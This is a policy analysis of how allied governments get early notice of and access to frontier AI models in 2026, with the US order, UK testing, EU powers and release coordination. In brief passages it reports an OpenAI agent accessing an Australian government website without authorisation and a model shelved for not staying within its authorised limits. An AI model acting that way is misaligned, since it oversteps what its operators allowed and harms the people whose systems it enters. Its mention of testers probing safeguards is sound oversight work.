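The immediate harm to allied defenders over the 18 days was probably modest, but it is difficult to measure. Nobody has published a count of flaws left open or attacks that succeeded because of the order. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, so losing it presumably slowed some repairs. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* identifies two of these members, Dragos and Cisco, both American companies.

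The effect on trust may last longer. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. Allies also concluded, as Brazil had about American nuclear fuel in the 1970s, that they needed another source. Bruno Retailleau, a French politician, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight, and other French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the main European developer of advanced models. In Britain, a group of companies that included BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Britain's £500 million fund for domestic AI developers and the Commission's proposed technology package both predated the order, but the order gave supporters of these policies a much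 better example to cite.

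## How allied governments learn of new AI models and get access

In late 2026, no published agreement required a government to tell its allies before an AI company released a new model. Allied governments learned of new models mainly from the companies, which let some public testing bodies examine the models early. The United States had the best access because most of the leading companies are American. In September, the White House reportedly told two of these companies to keep new models from British testers.

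| Channel | Who gets notice or access | How long before release | What they can do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US testing agreements** | A Commerce Department testing centre | No fixed period | Test the model and suggest changes | No |
| **US order of 2 June 2026** | US agencies, then "trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before the partners | Test the model and help choose the partners | No |
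| **British testing** | The UK AI Security Institute | No fixed period | Test the model and suggest changes | No |
| **EU AI Act** | The European Commission | Early notice that a large model exists; access mostly after launch | Demand information and access, or restrict the model in the EU | Yes |
| **G7 scheme** | Countries or companies still to be chosen | Not settled | Use models for cyber defence | Only under discussion in June |
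| **Five Country communiqué** | Not specified | "Timely" | Strengthen cyber security | No |

### The American channel

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for security risks. Under agreements from August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can suggest changes but cannot stop a launch. When the companies signed, CAISI planned to work with its British counterpart on its feedback to them, which gave at least one ally a way to learn of its findings.

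President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework with four stages:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
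3. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners use the model to protect critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The 30-day period is a maximum, and it ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company gives the US government a model on 1 March and allows the full period, the partners get it on 31 March. If the public launch follows on 30 April, US agencies will have had the model for 60 days and the partners for 30. An ally outside the list of partners will have had no early access unless the company or the US government chose to involve it.

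An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes how Trump called off a signing ceremony for the order in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The shorter period gives American officials less time to consult allies, but it also shortens allies' wait if Washington wants to finish its own review first.

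The order does not mention allies or foreign governments, though it names adversaries, state and local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks. It promises an "America First cybersecurity effort". But it leaves "trusted partners" undefined, so the text would not prevent the government from choosing a foreign hospital or testing institute.

Even on a generous reading, the order limits what allies could learn in two other ways. The NSA's threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered on that ground. The order also rules out using these provisions to require a licence to release models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it relied on export law.

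### The unpublished framework and the list of partners

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed the agencies had finished the framework by their 1 August deadline but gave no details of its contents. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August, although the order had called for developers to help design it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) adds that officials would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

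The framework was still confidential on 10 September, and CBS News (2026) reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish test results or reveal who had taken part. An allied government therefore cannot tell from public information whether a new model has been through the American review or what the reviewers found. Some US senators similarly objected to the lack of transparency around the June cut-off, noting that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had negotiated its end out of public view (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

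If the NSA published its tests, a company could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worried American officials most. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they do not explain why the criteria for choosing trusted partners should also be secret.

Those criteria matter a great deal to companies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that a place on the list may be among the most sought-after in corporate America. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the government still had no established criteria, so nobody could properly assess whether an organisation was eligible. It also criticised the NSA's role in both setting the threshold and deciding which models cross it.

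The federation, an American policy group, proposed that government-funded research centres such as MITRE check the assessments, and that the US standards agency publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Such criteria would also help organisations in allied countries, which now have no basis for arguing their case. A British hospital network or a German testing institute could at least argue that it did the same work as an American partner.

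### British testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) said AISI had tested more than 30 models, before and after deployment, "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". The institute has no power to require access to a model or to delay its launch.

Government testers can have a lot of influence when a company cooperates. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes Anthropic's account of its work with government researchers up to September 2025. The researchers received models at several stages of development, versions that the public never saw, and internal security information. They tried to get round early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. A tester who gets the model only after launch can find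 the same weaknesses, but by then customers are already using it.

A government that tests a model early also learns what attackers may soon be able to do. In April 2026 AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Banks and hospitals could act on a result like that without having the model.

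AISI also announced an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. These should help the partners develop their own tests and understand one another's results. They are less useful for getting access to models, because AISI cannot give its partners a company's model and probably has to keep some of what it learns confidential. If a company stops giving AISI its models, AISI's partners will also have less to learn from AISI.

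### The EU's power to demand access

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission about any general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The notice is due within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of the company learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model months before launch. But the notice does not have to give a release date, and crossing the threshold does not mean that a model is unusually dangerous, since ordinary flagship models cross it too.

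The Commission can also demand documents and, if they are not enough, access to the model, including its source code. It must give reasons and set a deadline. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and this is the only channel in which an objection has legal force.

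The EU's AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, so the European Commission can usually demand access to a model only once Europeans can use it. This power also helps little with models that companies do not offer in Europe.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could not rely on these powers in its negotiations with Anthropic. It wanted to use the company's restricted models to find flaws in European systems, not to check whether Anthropic was obeying the law.

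### The G7 talks and the Five Country communiqué

The June cut-off led allies to look for more dependable access. On 15 June, at the opening dinner of the G7 summit, representatives of several countries discussed wider access to American models with US Commerce Secretary Lutnick. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, cites a diplomat as saying that the "trusted partners" could be countries or companies.

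A scheme for countries would probably let the British government, for example, decide which British hospitals and banks most needed a model. Under a scheme for companies, Washington could approve or reject each hospital or bank, and the allied government might have no say. The company scheme would be closer to the June order, under which the US government and the developer select partners together.

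The leaders had not settled this when the summit ended on 17 June. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they promised closer coordination and asked financial and cybersecurity experts to study how advanced models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that the United States also had an interest in Europeans using the best models, because the two financial systems are connected. Two weeks later the United States lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, which probably made the scheme seem less urgent.

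The interior and security ministers of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August and committed in their communiqué to working more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security" (Australian Department of Home Affairs, *Five Country Ministerial 2026*, 2026).

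"Timely" could mean a month before launch or a month after. The ministers also did not specify which models they meant, who would receive them, or what would happen if a company refused. They expected access to come through cooperation with industry, and the United States did not promise the other four governments that it would let companies provide it. The wording resembles the June order's reference to early access "to promote secure innovation", so American officials could have accepted it without changing what they were doing.

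The ministers also discussed "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny" but did not publish any. This discussion may still be the more useful part of the communiqué. If the five governments could agree on such characteristics in advance, they would not have to argue about each model while its maker waited to launch it. The atomic declassification conferences of the 1940s had the same advantage.

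### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September, six days after the Sydney meeting ended, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, through its Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5.1, the public version, the same day.

AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations did. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before release. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI later wrote that Anthropic had made clear at launch that no organisation outside the United States had access. The other three allies at the Sydney meeting therefore did not have it either.

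ENISA started testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic had agreed to let it join Glasswing. By then Mythos 5 was no longer the latest version, and ENISA could not use Mythos 5.1. The Commission's legal powers were not much help because Anthropic was not offering the model in Europe. If the 5.1 versions share an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, the Commission could still argue that Fable 5.1's release in Europe entitles it to examine that model. Anthropic would probably answer that the Commission may examine only the product on sale.

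Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly or, according to Bloomberg, to AISI. Later in September, Politico and Bloomberg reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. By 25 September, Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

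The White House's request would explain the second refusal better than the first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that, according to a British government spokesperson, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, only days after Mythos 5.1 came out. If the request was already in force, OpenAI had either ignored it or obtained permission. Anthropic may instead have been acting cautiously on its own, as it had with Mythos 5 after the June controls ended.

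Britain spent several weeks trying to recover its access. Ministers raised it with the US government and AI companies, including at a gathering of developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as reversing an American policy that had required White House approval first.

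It is not clear that Britain regained all the access it had lost. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not specify all the models being tested. He did not announce that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. In the same month, Anthropic introduced several tiers of access to open its most powerful models to more security teams, according to iTnews' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

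Narayan was confident about future access but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". While the White House policy lasted, allies in effect needed US consent to test an American model. Britain had no matching right to be consulted and got the policy changed by lobbying. A smaller ally with less to offer might not have succeeded.

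Commentators on the dispute disagreed about how much Britain could do about this. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thought that the United States increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law might well secure access to models that companies sell in Britain but, like the EU's, it would not have covered a model available only to Americans.

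The United States also loses expertise when it excludes British testers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that Britain's AISI had more capacity overall than the American CAISI. If he is right, the companies went without some of the best available help in finding dangerous flaws before launch. The White House could reply that it only wanted to go first and that the British could test afterwards. That would be reasonable if the American review were short and the company then waited for the British one, but nothing published in 2026 required either.

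### Three ways to give allies earlier notice

Proposals for a more reliable system include coordinated disclosure, a transatlantic working group and a US-led partnership. They differ in whether an ally would get a warning, a chance to give its views, or access to the model.

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, developed a version for AI in 2024. In this version, a company or tester that finds a dangerous new capability reports it to a central coordinator, usually imagined as a government office. The coordinator judges how serious it is and warns the people who would have to defend against it. With Mythos 5.1, the coordinator could have told allied cyber agencies what kinds of attack the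 model could carry out and when customers would get it.

This option requires the least of the United States, because no foreigner has to receive the model. The June order set up something similar at home, a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies share newly discovered software flaws and coordinate repairs. But it covers the flaws that AI finds, not the models' abilities, and the order does not provide for foreign members. The main difficulty is deciding how much to reveal. A hospital would learn very little about what to fix from a warning that a model is good at attacking networks, but a list of the flaws the model has found would be very valuable to anyone who stole it.

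A transatlantic working group would bring American, British and EU officials together regularly to compare test results and discuss planned restrictions. Its value would depend on whether members had to raise a decision before making it. The looser promise made in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council did not prevent the chip rule of January 2025. A stronger version might require ten days' notice before a government restricts an ally's access. In an emergency, the government could act first and explain afterwards. The notice requirement would have suited the September dispute, in which there was no obvious emergency. It would not have given AISI the model, but British officials could have made their case before losing access rather than in the weeks that followed.

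In a US-led partnership, the United States would give selected allies access to advanced models in return for commitments, such as protecting the models from theft or adopting similar export controls. The G7's trusted-partner scheme might develop into such a partnership. The American licence exemption for quantum computers offers allies a comparable incentive. Of the three proposals, only this partnership could have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. It is also the most one-sided, because the United States would decide who joins and could add conditions later. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who commented on the Mythos 5.1 dispute from the American side, suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less. He was not speaking for the US government, but allies might reasonably expect officials to make similar demands.

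Coordinated disclosure looks easiest to start, since it could begin with a few cyber agencies that already trust one another. A partnership would be much safer for allies than their current informal access only if it had published rules on membership and withdrawal.

### Notice between rivals

The emergency mechanism that American and Chinese officials discussed in September has a narrower purpose. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A prompt message could prevent that without either side having to show the other a model. The mechanism is unlikely to cover planned releases, because a rival could use the warning to prepare its own attacks or rush out a competing product.

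Allies also need to hear about incidents. Narayan described how an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines had accessed material on an Australian government website without authorisation. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the largest models to the European Commission. The Five Country communiqué gives Australia no equivalent right to incident reports, though Washington can inform Australia through many other channels.

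## Does competition between AI companies undermine synchronised release?

Every proposal for earlier notice assumes that an AI company can delay releasing a finished model. Synchronised release would also require several producers or governments to release comparable capabilities on an agreed timetable. No such arrangement existed for frontier models in early December 2026, and a common objection is that competition would break it.

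The objection applies the undercutting game between exporters to AI companies. It rests on three claims: a company that waits loses some of its lead, some of its rivals are outside the arrangement and will not wait, and companies inside it can cheat by giving favoured customers early access, which is hard to detect. On this view, each company expects the others to release early and so does the same, perhaps with its home government's encouragement.

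Some of these claims have better evidence than others. A company that delays a release alone loses ground to its rivals, but it keeps its place if they wait as long as it does. Developers outside the arrangement are a greater problem, though most are some months behind, so the leaders have a little time to wait together.

### What a wait costs the leader

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from more than 50 tests into a single index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led it between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

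The US government's preview lasts at most 30 days. A company that waits that long while its rivals do not gives up about 61 per cent of a typical seven-week lead. The 90-day maximum in an earlier draft is nearly twice the typical lead. OpenAI's o1 (98 days) and o1-mini (96 days) are the only models since GPT-4 to have led for more than 90 days.

These percentages probably overstate the loss. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be longer on a stricter test. Customers also don't change suppliers whenever a new model takes first place.

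Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggests the loss is still real. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the technology blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Epoch's index is consistent with this. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, scored 161.0 at its launch on 9 June, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, on sale since 23 April, had scored 161.3. The difference is far too small to show which model was better, so Anthropic had no clear lead left in general capability by the time it launched. The index does not specifically measure hacking ability, where Mythos was strongest.

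If every company must wait equally long before release, none loses its lead over the others. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 March and company B finishes a similar one on 19 April. With no waiting rule, A has the market to itself for 49 days. If both must wait 30 days, A launches on 31 March and B on 19 May, so A still has 49 days, though both companies receive their revenue a month late.

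A common launch date would be much harder for A to accept. If both companies had to launch on 19 May, A would lose its entire lead. Any company that expected to be first would have little reason to sign. Companies are therefore more likely to agree to an equal waiting period, counted from the day each finishes its own model.

Equal waiting periods need a definition of "finished", since companies keep adjusting a model until launch and sometimes afterwards. A capability threshold could be easier to check. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one system Amodei has suggested, in which a model that reached a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before its maker could develop it further or deploy it. Each company would stop at the same level of capability, whenever it got there. A company with better safety research would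 pass sooner, so the rule would reward that research, as intended.

### Producers outside the arrangement

Suppose company C has not joined the arrangement and finishes a comparable model on 20 March. The rule would make A launch 11 days after C instead of 19 days before. How long members can wait without being overtaken depends on how far behind the outsiders are.

Open-weight models matter most here, because nobody can withdraw one once it has been published. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. That test favours the open-weight model, and when Epoch AI required it to have scored higher, the lag grew to six months.

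Epoch thinks its estimate may understate the gap for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them more heavily to public tests. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the index does not include them.

Most of the important outsiders are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which matter more for a model like Mythos, but two models are a small sample. The table shows how much of each lead a wait would use up.

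| Length of wait | Typical lead at the top (7 weeks) | Average open-weight lag (4 months) | Average Chinese lag (7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | 29% | 11% | 7% |
| **30 days** | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| **60 days** | 122% | 49% | 28% |
| **90 days** | 184% | 74% | 42% |

If all the leading American companies waited 30 days, they would still launch about three months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. A 90-day wait would cut that lead to about one month on average, and in some cases to nothing.

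The average lag between rival models is an unreliable guide to how soon the next one will catch up. On 17 July, only 38 days after Fable 5's launch, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. The model had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to a CNBC report reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, took it as a warning that the rest of the world would not "play by our rules". The report mentions one independent test on which Kimi K3 beat the American models, which is weak evidence that it equals them overall. But a government planning a 90-day wait would have to allow for the possibility that a rival catches up before the wait ends.

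German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that American export controls cannot reach Chinese AI models. It says the best of these are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon but reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. In the 1990s, export controls on encryption gained no useful delay because foreign products were already as good as American ones. Controls are more useful when AI companies have a lead of several months, but only until foreign competitors catch up.

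### A formal model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out a well-known model of this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). It makes these assumptions:

- Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random from a range between 0 and some maximum *m*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.
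- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. If it is not safe, everyone gets 0.
- Winning safely is worth 1. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *D*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the follower cuts its safety to win when *s* is greater than *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or *s* = 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

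With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8. A narrow lead is dangerous in this model because a careful leader would lose the race.

The model also implies that notice can make both competitors take more risks, by telling them how close they are. When *m* and *e* are both 0.6 and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the average gap in capability is 0.2 and the average safety level falls to about 0.33. But a leader that learns it is ahead by more than 0.3 chooses a higher safety level than it would have without that information.

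A binding minimum level of safety solves the problem inside the group. If both teams must choose at least 0.8, the leader can choose 0.8 and still beat the other team. An outsider that takes no precautions can overtake the leader only if it is less than 0.8 behind. As in the timing result, how far behind the outsiders are limits how careful the members can be together.

Real competition is mostly less severe than competition in the model. The model has a single race whose winner takes everything, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and second place can be very profitable. The model's teams also gain nothing from a reputation for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits choose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice and tell its competitors so, and the competitors then take more interest in the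 practice. If he is right, some precautions help a company recruit, which partly offsets the disadvantage of taking them.

Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he accepts that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi gives this second effect more weight in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by staying at the front to set an example, Anthropic also gives its competitors a reason to build more powerful systems faster. Recruitment can probably spread practices that are fairly easy to adopt, but it is less likely to make a company accept a three-month delay that its competitors avoid.

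### Early access that outsiders cannot see

Competitors learn of a public launch within minutes, so no company could secretly break an agreement on public launch dates. Restraint in the undercutting game is easiest when companies can detect a violation this quickly.

Private access is much harder to police. Suppose several companies agree to launch on 1 June, but one lets a large bank use its model from April under a confidentiality agreement. The bank gets a two-month head start and the company gets a valuable customer. The other companies may never find out. To cover such deals, a timetable would have to apply from the first outside user onward and require companies to disclose who that user was.

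Such access is valuable even when it is entirely official. RUSI describes early access for the US government as a possible "moat" and an advantage in winning public contracts. It also thinks a company may be worth more if the government names it a trusted partner. Without a common standard, each company also negotiates its own terms with the government, and one that refuses an unfavourable condition risks a competitor accepting it.

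Companies also use their new models internally before releasing them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. A synchronised release would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one. The leader would therefore lose less by waiting, because it would give up sales but could still use the model for research. It also means that a release timetable alone would do little to slow the race.

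Anthropic has tried a rule of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety work during that time. *Tech Trenches* objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety, and that nobody outside the company could check the dates.

The blog makes the same complaint about Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Outsiders never saw the original date. But the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The blog accepts that the company probably delayed something.

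Independent evaluators could fill much of this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By late November the company had started working with some evaluators. With that access, they could see when a model was finished and who was using it. To enforce an agreement, evaluators would have to be inside every member company, and the arrangement still would not cover companies that never joined.

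### How companies and their governments behaved in 2026

The clearest example of competition shortening a wait came in April, after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, by Axios's count. (The Next Web gives 11, which may include only the named founding partners.) A week later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, OpenAI offered thousands of verified defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work. Within weeks, rival models scored similarly to Mythos Preview on tests of hacking ability.

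In a statement in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), OpenAI presented its wider access as better policy than restricting advanced capabilities to "a very small group of approved partners". That criticism may have been sincere, since a hospital outside Anthropic's group needed to repair its software as much as one inside. But it was also good marketing, and it turned Anthropic's caution into an opportunity for OpenAI.

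Even so, OpenAI kept staged release, though competition made the early group much larger. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes several levels of identity checks, with GPT-5.4-Cyber reserved for users at the highest level. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and release to only a few organisations.

Anthropic had already acknowledged the disadvantage of waiting alone. In February it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is strong evidence for the competition argument, because the company had built its reputation on safety and would have preferred to keep the pledge. But it later acted more cautiously than the policy required, delaying training of its next model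 without any matching promise from its rivals.

In June, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first because the US government had asked it to. A White House official told CNBC that decisions on timing rested entirely with the companies, while another source expected future releases to need explicit government approval of the partners. OpenAI accepted the delay despite competition, but the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier had given it good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

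Three months later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. No competitor had agreed to hold back a model in return, so this is the best example of a company waiting on its own. But a model that ignores its instructions endangers OpenAI and its customers, who would blame the company for the damage. A company has less reason to delay a model that works as intended and mainly harms strangers, through criminal misuse. Allied governments are at least as concerned about that kind of model.

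Governments, as well as competing companies, can break a release timetable. In September, the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold models from British testers because it wanted the US to go first. An arrangement between companies would therefore not protect allies unless the US government joined it.

### Pacing the frontier, September to December

Amodei's September essay called for something close to a synchronised timetable. He proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments later try to include authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. On 29 September several companies signed the White House's voluntary self-policing accord.

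According to *Tech Trenches*, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting progress, so these launches did not contradict his proposal, but they suggest that general agreement among the companies had little effect on their release schedules.

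On 30 November Amodei asked for legislation, proposing that every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government have the authority to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a proposal for shared limits that would require a company to prove its safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios report, the previous eleven weeks had produced no new laws and no real enforcement.

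Amodei's own company, Anthropic, illustrated the problem he wanted the law to solve. It had paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better, and he called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about 86 per cent of the typical lead in Epoch's index. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

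Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep out smaller ones. Sacks argued that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that a large company with a single family of models can absorb, while a business making many small custom models cannot. This is a serious objection to applying the same rules to everyone, but limiting a waiting period to the few most capable models would avoid most of it. That limit would leave some risks unaddressed, because small models can also be dangerous, particularly when users can download them and remove their safeguards.

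The companies' requests fit the undercutting game quite well. Each would accept a delay that applied to all of them but is reluctant to accept a long one alone. This supports the claim that competition discourages voluntary waiting, although it counts against the conclusion that producers will always refuse to wait. However, companies can easily promise to accept a delay while no law requires one, and some may lobby against the details of a real bill.

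Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that even a successful domestic slowdown would be too short. He thinks making very advanced AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement that includes China is probably necessary. Whether a delay is long enough depends on its purpose. A month may be enough for hospitals and banks to repair flaws that a new model can find, but the lags in the table are far too short for solving basic problems in controlling AI.

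### Meltdown and Spectre

Competitors have kept a joint timetable before, although not for the launch of a product. In 2017 researchers found two serious flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in the processors that run most of the world's computers. These processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need and running them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces stay in its fast memory, and an attacker can use them to work out secrets such as passwords. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, while Spectre also affected those of AMD and Arm.

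Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, told the three chip companies about the flaws on 1 June 2017. The chip companies then brought in the companies that could distribute repairs, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, and the developers of the Linux operating system. Other researchers found the same flaws independently and also kept them secret. Project Zero normally published after 90 days, but it agreed to wait because the repairs were difficult, and the group set publication for 9 January 2018.

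The secret was kept for 216 days and came out on 3 January, six days before the planned date. The Linux developers work in public, so anyone could see them rushing through a large change without a convincing explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer proposed exempting his company's chips from the change, and his short justification gave a clue to the cause. The Register, a technology news site, reported a flaw in Intel's chips on 2 January. The next day a researcher showed that an attack worked, and the companies published what they knew.

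Commercial rivalry played a small part in this. The Linux fix for Meltdown slowed computers down, and AMD did not want its customers' computers slowed to fix a flaw its chips did not have. But AMD had kept quiet for almost seven months, when it could have told buyers that Meltdown was Intel's problem. The larger cause was that many people needed to know about the flaw, and some of them worked in public.

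Intel's choice of whom to warn was more controversial. It did not tell the US government's computer emergency team before the news became public, and later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. The Chinese government could therefore have learned of the flaws before the US government, although there is no public evidence that it did. Allied governments had no formal right to a warning either. Many smaller cloud companies also started their repairs only after attackers had read the same news.

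Long preparation did not guarantee good fixes. On 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

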